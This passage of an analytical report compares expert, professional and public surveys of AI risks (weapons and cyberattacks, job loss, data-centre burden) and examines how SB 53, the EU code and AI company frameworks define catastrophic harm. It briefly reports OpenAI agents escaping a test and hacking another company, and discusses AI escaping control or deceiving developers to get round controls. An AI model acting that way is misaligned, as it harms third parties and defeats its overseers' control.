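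In the Zurich experiments, headlines about existential threats made people more afraid, which also complicates the psychological explanation that people protect themselves from frightening messages by dismissing them. People may become more afraid and still do nothing, so campaigners could be right about which messages work even if their explanation is wrong.

Trippenbach and colleagues consider one counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed opinion and policy even though its subject was mass death. They reply that nuclear war was never as abstract as an AI takeover, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many viewers remembered the Second World War. Their reply is reasonable, but it implies that messages about dangerous AI should become more persuasive once people can point to real incidents. The message test took place before OpenAI's agents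 hacked another company in the summer of 2026, so the messages might rank differently if the test were repeated.

Seismic's involvement gives the researchers little reason to favour a message about jobs over one about extinction. They are telling readers who already take extinction seriously that the argument that persuaded them probably won't persuade others. Campaigners also lose if they choose a message that doesn't work.

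Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday concerns to create demand for policies that also reduce catastrophic risks. This is the weakest step in their argument. Some policies could address both, such as a requirement to test powerful models before release, but people who fear for their jobs may ask for something else. The Argument found that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems people fear, and neither would make it harder to use AI in an attack.

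## A study of 272 experts ranking 24 AI risks

Specialists in AI risk, unlike respondents in most general polls, put misuse ahead of job loss. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the top three concerns of 26.8% of them, the highest share for any of the 24 AI risks listed. Experts who rated the severity of this risk gave it, on average, a 21.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, even if nobody died.

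### How the experts answered

The researchers, mostly from MIT and the University of Queensland, emailed people in a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to suggest colleagues. Of the 826 people they invited in these two ways, 163 completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. All participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

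People who choose a career in AI risk presumably think AI is risky, and those who volunteer for a survey about it may be even more worried, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Only nine participants said they worked for a leading AI company, while 102 worked at universities.

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. The experts first answered in September 2025, then saw charts of the group's answers and other participants' comments in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

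Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and later rounds let experts correct an answer if they had misread a definition. But some experts may have moved towards the group without good reason, as the outbreak forecasters may have done. The researchers also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, so a busy expert could leave them unchanged.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks, and again for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they take practical, cost-effective ones.

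The researchers turned these points into a severity score by numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and taking a weighted average. In an example from *Severity × Likelihood*, published by MIT FutureTech, which led the study, a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. Multiplying each probability by its level's number gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a score of 2.55.

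Very different dangers can get the same severity score. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, such as 50 deaths, scores 3. So does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of killing more than a million people, even though that risk would kill more than 500,000 people on average. The estimated chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide to rare disasters than the severity score.

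### Results for the four worries

Only three of the 24 categories cover the four worries, because cyberattacks and biological weapons share one.

| Worry | Category in the study | Experts in this area | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Named as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
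| Job loss | Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 3.44 or lower | 11% to about 19% | 11% | 21.6% or lower |
| Data-centre burden | Environmental harm | 34 | 3.44 or lower | 17% | 12% | 21.6% or lower |

The 17% for environmental harm comes from an account of the study by PPC Land, a marketing news site. The range for inequality and unemployment follows from other results. Mitigations lowered the chance of catastrophe most for four other risks, by eight to ten percentage points, so the reduction for inequality was probably no more than eight. Adding eight points to the 11% that remained after mitigation gives an upper limit of about 19%.

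Three risks tied for the highest severity score: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and competitive dynamics (developers or countries taking risks to win a race). Power centralisation (3.47) and false information (3.44) completed the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks also ranked first among the top five concerns, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Inequality and environmental harm were outside the top five on both lists.

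Weapons and cyberattacks lose their lead over environmental harm when the experts assume practical mitigations. The experts expected these to remove nine of the 21 points for weapons and cyberattacks, but only five of the 17 for environmental harm. Weapons may be easier to control than the demand for electricity, though Saeri and colleagues point out that a higher starting figure also has more room to fall. The survey described the mitigations in a single sentence, so the experts may have had different measures in mind, such as better passwords or a treaty on autonomous weapons.

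In their comments, some experts explained why they thought a substantial risk would remain. One expected attackers and defenders to reach a rough balance once both had capable AI, but thought new kinds of attack would still get through. This expert compared such attacks to earthquakes, which people can't prevent but can prepare for and rebuild after. Another argued that inequality was too deeply rooted in economic and social systems for modest measures to remove it.

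A government deciding what to tackle first would also need to know how much each measure costs and how much it reduces risk. The researchers didn't ask about either, and they say their ranking reflects perceived danger, not costs and benefits.

Environmental harm only partly matches data-centre burden. Its definition covers energy use, materials and carbon emissions but doesn't mention household bills or noise, so a resident's worry about paying more for electricity doesn't clearly fit the category.

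### A million deaths or $100 billion

The experts had descriptions of each level for ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. The table gives the levels for physical harm and financial loss, as MIT FutureTech lists them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
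| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied. One expert gave the example of AI putting a million software engineers, each earning $100,000, out of work for a year, and noted that this could happen even in a future that was good for humanity. Nobody would die, so the physical harm would be negligible, but the lost pay would come to $100 billion. That makes the overall rating catastrophic, the same as for an epidemic that kills two million people.

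The two thresholds are equivalent only if each death counts as a loss of $100,000. In calculating deaths from biological attacks, Righetti equated $100 billion with 12,000 deaths, which values each death more than 80 times as highly. At that value, a million deaths would equal a loss of more than $8 trillion. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than 0.1% of annual output.

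Job losses could reach this threshold without mass unemployment. If each worker lost a year's pay of $60,000, about 1.7 million job losses over the five years the experts considered would be enough. That is eight times Goldman Sachs's count of layoffs, but only about one in 2,000 of the world's workers. Environmental harm could also cost enough to qualify. If each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, 500 million tonnes would do $100 billion.

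The low financial threshold also raises the rating for cyberattacks. About 16 thefts the size of the Binance one would reach it without killing anyone. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. The researchers raised the threshold from $10 billion after six experts tested the survey, because some risks were already costing more than that every year.

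If all the experts had agreed that cyberattacks were already over the threshold, they should have put the chance of catastrophe close to 100%. The average was 21%, so many of them must have blamed AI for less of the damage or had something more dramatic in mind. An average can hide such a split, since it would also be about 21% if one expert in five said 90% and the others said 4%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

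The wording of the scale may have added to the disagreement. It describes a catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse to global economic collapse", but the amount beside it starts at $100 billion, which a large economy could absorb. An expert who relied on the description would have imagined something far worse than one who relied on the amount. The scale also had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one expert asked which to choose.

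Using the highest level also gives a risk up to ten chances to qualify as catastrophic. If each of ten kinds of harm had an independent 2% chance of becoming catastrophic, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The effect would be smaller in practice, because the kinds of harm are related and some hardly apply to certain risks.

Saeri and colleagues reply that they needed one scale to compare very different harms and adapted the best one they could find. They acknowledge that harms at the same level may not be equally severe. Permanent authoritarian rule, for instance, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also say that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their most prominent result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least that chance, therefore depends partly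 on where they set the thresholds.

The case for urgent action also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the study for the public, describes a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" under most established frameworks. The frameworks cited in the study itself are guidelines for dam safety, where a failure can drown a whole town. A 10% chance of a million deaths would be intolerable, but governments accept a considerable risk of recession in any five-year period, and a recession in a large country can easily cost more than $100 billion.

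### Hackers, drones and germs in one category

The weapons and cyberattacks category covers malware, autonomous weapons, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An expert who feared armed drones but thought chatbots were useless to terrorists could have chosen this category. The study therefore can't show whether experts worry more about cyberattacks or biological misuse. Saeri and colleagues say that finer categories would have made an already long survey unmanageable.

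Other forecasts suggest that biological attacks account for a minority of the 21%. The panel in the 2025 forecasting study put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, or about 1.5% over five years. For a world in which AI matches top virologists, they put it at 1.5% a year, or about 7% over five years. However, Saeri's experts could have been much more worried about biology than that panel was.

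A category that combines several dangers also has an advantage when respondents can choose only three. Experts who worried about work had to choose between "inequality and unemployment" and "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", which covers disruption to creative and knowledge-based industries. The definition of power centralisation also mentions inequality. An expert who was generally worried about AI's effect on the economy could have chosen any of the three.

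But weapons and cyberattacks probably lost some support to "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that can do things such as deceive people, develop weapons, attack computers or spread copies of themselves. Saeri and colleagues classify harm under weapons and cyberattacks if a person has to use AI as a weapon to cause it, and under dangerous capabilities if it could result from misuse, an accident or an AI system with the wrong goals.

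The researchers admit that an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could fit both categories, though they describe the two as mutually exclusive by design in their supplementary material. Between 26.8% and 48.4% of the experts chose at least one of the two as a top concern, depending on how many chose both.

The chances of catastrophe from the two categories, 21.0% and 21.5%, probably cover some of the same events, so adding them would count some disasters twice. Treating all 18 risks that reached 10% as independent would be even more misleading, because it would put the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 at 85% or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this because catastrophes from different risks are likely to be correlated.

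### Small leads and different judges

Weapons and cyberattacks may have ranked first among the top concerns by only seven people. The published percentages for the top five are consistent with 213 respondents but not with 272, and of those 213, 57 would have chosen weapons and cyberattacks and 50 power centralisation. The lead is 3.3 percentage points, while the margin of error on it would be about eight points for a random sample of that size if the two choices were unrelated, so another panel could easily have put power centralisation first.

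The result still shows unusually wide concern about weapons and cyberattacks. Each expert chose three of the 24 risks, so on average 12.5% of experts would choose any given risk. More than twice that share chose this one, though nearly three-quarters left it out of their top three.

The estimates of catastrophe are just as uncertain. The table shows the five risks with the highest severity scores.

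| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

All five intervals overlap, and the order of the first four could easily be chance. The 8.2-point gap separating false information from weapons and cyberattacks is more convincing, because a rough calculation that treats the two groups of experts as independent gives a margin of error of just under eight points.

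Different experts also rated the severity of different risks, because each rated only the areas they said they knew. If security specialists are gloomier than labour economists, weapons will look more dangerous than unemployment even if the two are equally dangerous. Saeri and colleagues wanted specialists because distinguishing between 24 technical risks takes detailed knowledge. They accept that experts may be especially worried about their own field.

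The question about top concerns avoids part of this problem, because every expert could choose from the full list. The two methods ranked some risks quite differently. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity.

Even if experts favoured their own subjects, that is unlikely to explain why weapons and cyberattacks were a top concern, because 15 other risks had more experts on the panel. Lack of transparency had the most, 163, and didn't reach the top five. Any such favouritism would have counted against environmental harm, which had the fewest experts.

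### Forecasters gave much lower figures

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Their study's estimate of 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is 60 times the highest of these. They attribute the gap partly to definitions, since one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths, compared with one million in their study.

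How much this explains depends on how quickly the chance of a disaster falls as the number of deaths rises. If a disaster that is 800 times as deadly is 800 times less likely, 21% becomes 0.026%, which is within the tournaments' range. If the chance falls only with the square root of the number of deaths, 21% becomes 0.74%, about twice the top of the range. Both calculations treat the whole 21% as a forecast of mass death, but some of it reflects financial and other harm, so the experts' implied chance of 800 million deaths would be lower.

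The choice of participants probably matters too. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often consider extreme outcomes much more likely than forecasters with good track records do. They say their experts' probabilities may therefore be less well calibrated, so events given a 20% chance might not happen 20% of the time.

The researchers defend their results as broadly within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. This is a loose standard, because if the experts' figures were ten times too high, the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks would be 2.1%, and none of the 24 risks would reach 10%.

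The answer format may have pushed the estimates up. People who divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put something in each, and an even split would give catastrophe 20 points. That could help explain why the experts gave every risk, even exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe after mitigations.

It is also unclear how much of the danger AI adds. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not only AI. Grilo suggested that if they would barely change, people may be associating AI with risks it hasn't increased. One of the study's experts had similarly asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. The two methods could give very different answers for cyberattacks,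 which already cost a great deal before chatbots existed.

The experts gave their final answers in November 2025, almost a year before Britain and Japan reported a surge in cyberattacks linked to AI. They might now consider a catastrophe from cyberattacks more likely. They might also focus more on hackers and less on biological weapons, but the study wouldn't show that change because it combines the two in one category.

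### A bank as sponsor

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank didn't influence how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data, and the core research team declares no competing interests. Two co-authors work for the bank and may have taken part as experts, as most of the co-authors did. But two people out of about 213 could have changed the result for any top concern by only about one percentage point.

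A bank has no obvious reason to want weapons ranked above unemployment, although it would benefit from more public effort against hackers. It has a clearer interest in who deals with the risks. The experts gave the main responsibility for most risks to governments and the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which suits a bank that builds its services on those models.

The experts also gave companies that use AI moderate to high responsibility for many of the risks. One expert argued that when chatbots replace call-centre workers, the company that runs the call centre is responsible for looking after those workers, not the company that made the chatbot.

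## Security professionals, AI researchers and business leaders

Not all experts share the Delphi panel's ranking, which put weapons and cyberattacks ahead of job loss. US security professionals also put misuse first, but the wording of their question made them unlikely to choose job loss. AI researchers described their greatest worry in their own words, and their answers varied so much that no single worry reached 11%. Business and policy leaders from around the world put cybersecurity well ahead of unemployment, and unemployment ahead of biological weapons.

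### A question about national security

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 US security professionals, conducted between April 30 and July 15, 2026, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Most (72%) put adversarial misuse in their top three, and 51% included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding decisions to AI tied for third, at 39%.

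Economic disruption wasn't among these four, so at most 39% can have chosen it. But the question was about national security, so we can infer little from this about how much these professionals worry about jobs. A retired general who expects AI to put millions of people out of work could reasonably leave unemployment out of an answer about national security.

Biological misuse didn't have its own option either. The survey gave "AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons" as an example of adversarial misuse, so the 72% includes people who fear only one of the two. In Washington, "adversary" usually means a rival state, so some respondents may have been thinking of China's armed forces rather than criminals or terrorists.

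Optional sections covered the two dangers separately. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 57% expected AI to favour attackers over defenders in the near term. They were most concerned about AI finding software flaws and turning them into attacks, which 52% called a critical risk. In written comments, many expected AI to exploit existing weaknesses faster and more often rather than invent new kinds of attack. British officials described the autumn's attacks similarly.

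Only 25 people answered the questions on biological and chemical weapons, and 52% of them thought AI favoured attackers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so the two sections can't show which danger the professionals consider worse. A third of the biology group thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of bioweapons development, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. But respondents disagreed about how much AI's ability to design pathogens matters. One called design "not nearly as important as the ability to actually grow pathogens". AI did little to give novices that kind of practical skill in the 2025 laboratory trial.

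IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and followed up on others whom respondents suggested. Of the respondents, 85% already worked on the risks or opportunities of AI, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have helped those near the top. Still, misuse led disinformation by 21 points, or about 23 people, which is a large gap for the order of the options to explain.

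Although respondents ranked misuse first, the median respondent still put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. IST stopped collecting answers six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked another company, so concern about control could now be higher.

These professionals were less inclined than the public to put safety before speed: 32% leaned towards safety, 29% leaned towards speed, and 38% chose a balanced approach. Just over half of those who took a side favoured safety, compared with large majorities in public polls. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but someone who fears a hostile state's use of AI has an obvious reason to want the United States to develop it quickly.

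### AI researchers in their own words

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who develop, apply or study AI. In June and July 2024, the team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited.

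One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, some of which appear below.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Energy and resource use | 1.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |
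| Security risks | 1.2% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

Malicious use ranked 3.5 points ahead of jobs. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on that gap would be about 1.4 points. There was no category for biological weapons, and any mention of them would probably have been counted under malicious use.

To create the categories, one researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 codes. The team refined these together, then coded every answer by hand, giving some answers two or three codes. The team had tried to sort the answers with software, without success. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

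The line between the top two categories is particularly unclear. O'Donovan and colleagues define malicious use as intentional harm and misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use. Yet their example of misuse is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds intentional. Their example of malicious use mentions profit-hungry corporations as well as bad actors, so even malicious use covers more than hackers and terrorists. Karanam says respondents seldom explained what kind of misuse they had in mind. Combining the two categories gives at most 20.5%, almost three times the share for jobs, but this total includes people worried about careless users.

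The finding that only 3% worried most about existential risk also depends on the categories. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), general fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). If no answer was counted twice, these and existential risk add up to about 12%, slightly more than malicious use. That total is too broad a measure of existential worry, because a worry about control needn't involve human extinction. But 3% probably undercounts the people whose main worry was powerful AI that humans can't control.

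O'Donovan and colleagues say their result corrects the focus on long-term, speculative risks. Researchers who wanted to emphasise extinction might have defined the categories differently. The choice of categories also affects the result for jobs, since inequality (3.8%) and loss of skills (2.3%) were counted separately.

The answers also date from the summer of 2024, when AI could do far less programming and other office work than it can now. Researchers today might worry more about jobs, misuse or loss of control, but the survey can't show which of these worries has grown most.

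### The same researchers, given a list

The researchers also chose possible negative effects of AI from a list that Britain's Office for National Statistics had used in a 2023 survey. Cybercrime ranked third, behind disinformation and the use of people's data without consent. In the open answers, security risks and fraud together accounted for about 2%. The gap is large even though some of the answers about malicious use no doubt referred to hackers. Polls of the public found a similar gap for job loss.

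The British public had chosen the same top three from the list. This agreement surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's. The public ranked worse customer service fourth and the researchers ranked less social contact fourth, so job loss wasn't in either group's top four.

The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year later, though the team found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and the rest. The researchers and the British public disagreed more about whether AI's benefits make up for its dangers. Among the researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public.

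### Experts worry less about jobs

In the United States, experts and the public also disagree about jobs. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, draws on 2024 surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. eWeek reports that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.

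The experts may understand the technology's limits better. They also work in a field that benefits when AI spreads, and many could expect higher pay while other workers expect to lose their jobs. Technical knowledge doesn't always make people optimistic about employment. Among Anthropic's staff, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

The public has become more pessimistic about jobs since 2024, and the experts may have too, so that year's 25-point gap could now be wider or narrower.

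### Business and policy leaders

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 business leaders, academics, officials and others in August and September 2025. Of these, 38% came from business, 24% from academia and 10% from government. Respondents rated the severity of 33 global risks over two years and over ten, and chose the one most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

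| Risk | Chosen as most likely to cause a crisis in 2026 | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber insecurity | 3% | 6th | 8th |
| Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 2% | 13th | 14th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 1% | 28th | 20th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 4% | 30th | 5th |

Cyber insecurity ranked well above unemployment over both periods, but neither item mentions AI. A bank executive could have rated them with ordinary password theft or a recession in mind. The weapons item combines three kinds of weapon with accidents, so it can't show how respondents rated biological misuse.

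AI came eighth when people chose one risk for 2026, but 30th for severity over two years. Both rankings are possible if about 50 people (4%) were very worried about AI and most of the others weren't. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's dangers as still distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. For example, someone who fears AI-enabled hacking may rate cyber insecurity as severe and give AI a low score.

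Respondents also seem to have considered how likely each event was. Over a two-year horizon, they ranked pollution ninth and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons 28th, although a nuclear war would do far more damage than two years of pollution. The survey asked for the "likely impact", so a terrible but improbable event could get a low score. Over ten years, the full sample ranked these weapons 20th, while the 139 respondents under 30 ranked them tenth.

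### What companies admit in public

Company documents are a somewhat better guide than surveys to what a business takes seriously, because a business leader can express concern in a survey without acting on it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any mention of the 24 risks in the Delphi study. They collected the documents in early 2026 and published their results in October.

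Of the 100 largest companies, 35% acknowledged the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, second only to discrimination (41%). Environmental harm was acknowledged by 16%, and inequality and unemployment by 3%, while 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimate that among the 1,000 largest companies, 62% acknowledged none and 16% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks.

Self-interest could explain much of the gap between companies' concern about cyberattacks and their concern about jobs. A cyberattack costs a company money, whereas replacing call-centre staff with chatbots may save it money and mostly harms the staff. Saeri and colleagues say companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to other people. Even in the sectors that the Delphi panel considered extremely vulnerable to inequality and unemployment, only 5% of the largest companies acknowledged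 the risk.

The law may also have contributed. US public companies must already describe how they manage cybersecurity risks, and adding a sentence about AI there is easier than discussing layoffs, which will alarm employees. The 3% may also slightly understate concern about work, because a quarter of the largest companies acknowledged the separate risk that AI could devalue human creativity.

Weapons and cyberattacks scored highly with both the companies and the Delphi panel, but across all the risks there was no clear relationship between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. For example, none of the 100 largest companies mentioned power centralisation, which was among the experts' top concerns.

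Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks in their documents, three more than the number that acknowledged a specific risk. They rarely explained which risk a measure was meant to reduce, so an outsider can't tell whether the companies that mention cyberattacks do more to prevent them than those that don't. Some may do a great deal without disclosing it, since publicity could help attackers or invite criticism.

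The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important AI companies, because they weren't publicly listed when the researchers drew the sample in December 2025. The results therefore don't cover what either company discloses about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Profession, wording or self-selection?

People probably disagree partly because they do different work. Security professionals spend their careers thinking about hostile states, while machine-learning researchers may spend every day with systems that make mistakes. But the World Economic Forum reports that its business, government, academic and other groups generally agree on the most severe risks over the next two years. In the London survey, researchers at companies were only slightly more likely than those at universities to name jobs (9% compared with 7%).

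The wording of the questions seems to affect the answers more than the respondents' profession does. The same London researchers gave cybercrime very different weight when they were shown a list than when they answered in their own words, so neither their profession nor the choice of participants can explain the change. The gap between Pew's experts and the public is harder to attribute to wording, because both groups answered the same question about jobs.

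Self-selection could have changed the order of concerns in the London survey, but it probably can't explain why so few people named existential risk. If researchers who worried most about jobs were a third less likely to respond than those who worried most about malicious use, the two groups would be about equally common among everyone the team invited. If people who worried most about existential risk were half as likely to respond as everyone else, they would still make up less than 7% of those invited.

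The World Economic Forum's groups may also agree partly because of who took part. Ministers and chief executives who answer its surveys may attend the same meetings and read the same reports, and so have more in common than ministers and chief executives in general.

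## What laws and AI companies treat as catastrophic

Most of the expert surveys put security ahead of jobs, and the rules that lawmakers and AI companies have written do so even more clearly. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) for the most powerful models. Three leading AI companies also have voluntary policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

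All five texts cover biological misuse, and none lists unemployment or the burden of data centres as a danger that companies must assess. They differ most on cyberattacks.

| Text | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Unemployment | Data-centre burden | How bad the harm must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
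| EU code | Yes | Yes | Not among the four named risks | Not among the four named risks | No fixed number |
| Anthropic | No threshold in this policy | Yes, two thresholds | No | No | "Catastrophic"; for the higher threshold, comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | No | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | No | "Severe", with no number |

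### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

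The law also counts only certain actions by the model. Giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts, as does escaping the control of its developer or user. Cyberattacks and crimes such as murder and theft count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a catastrophe. On the five-level scale that Saeri and colleagues gave experts, 51 deaths would be "substantial" harm, the middle level, and $1 billion in damage would be "severe".

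The rule on cyberattacks covers only those an AI model carries out without meaningful oversight. The $6.3 billion stolen from Binance in October 2026 was more than six times the law's financial limit, and the law counts intangible property, so stolen cryptocurrency should qualify. But the rule doesn't cover that theft, because people planned and ran it. A similar theft in which criminals directed a powerful AI model at every stage would probably not count either, although the legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern. If an attacker gave an AI agent a target and left it alone for a week, a court might have to decide whether any meaningful oversight remained, because the law doesn't define the phrase.

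The law sets no such condition for biological misuse. It covers a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon even if the terrorist supervises every step, unless the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model.

Job loss can't meet California's definition at any scale, because lost wages aren't damage to property and thousands of separate decisions by employers aren't a single incident. If a million software engineers lost a year's pay, the $100 billion loss would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in California. Higher electricity bills don't meet the definition either, because they come from running data centers and not from anything the model does.

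From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and the companies that develop them. The department doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the annual process won't prompt legislators to reconsider which harms count as catastrophic.

The law requires companies to disclose risks and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but doesn't give the state power to block a model. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test and hacked another company in 2026 did roughly what the law describes as an unsupervised cyberattack. But the incident would probably be reportable only if somebody was hurt, the damage exceeded $1 billion, or the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls.

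### Europe's four named risks

Companies that sign the EU code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Unlike SB 53, the code doesn't limit its cyber category to attacks a model carries out alone.

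Companies must also look for other risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, lists the broad types they have to consider, including threats to public health, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. A company could decide that mass unemployment falls under one of these types, but it would have to add that risk on its own initiative, and a company that sells software for office work has little reason to do so.

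The burden of data centres fits the AI Act's definition of systemic risk less well, because the Act ties that risk to a model's capabilities. A model can use a great deal of electricity without being capable of anything dangerous. The Act deals with energy separately by requiring developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption.

The code sets no number of deaths or level of financial loss that makes a risk unacceptable. Each company sets its own criteria and has to keep adding safeguards until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This approach can cover dangers that are hard to measure in deaths, such as manipulation of an election, but two companies could accept very different risks and both comply.

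### Why OpenAI's test leaves out unemployment

OpenAI uses five conditions to choose the dangers it tracks most closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI says biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself meet all five.

Mass unemployment could meet some of these conditions. Five million workers who each lost a year's pay of $60,000 would lose $300 billion, enough to count as severe. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because layoffs usually spread over years and governments can respond with benefits, retraining or taxes. But the harm to an individual may be permanent, as when a truck driver loses his trade at 58 and never earns as much again.

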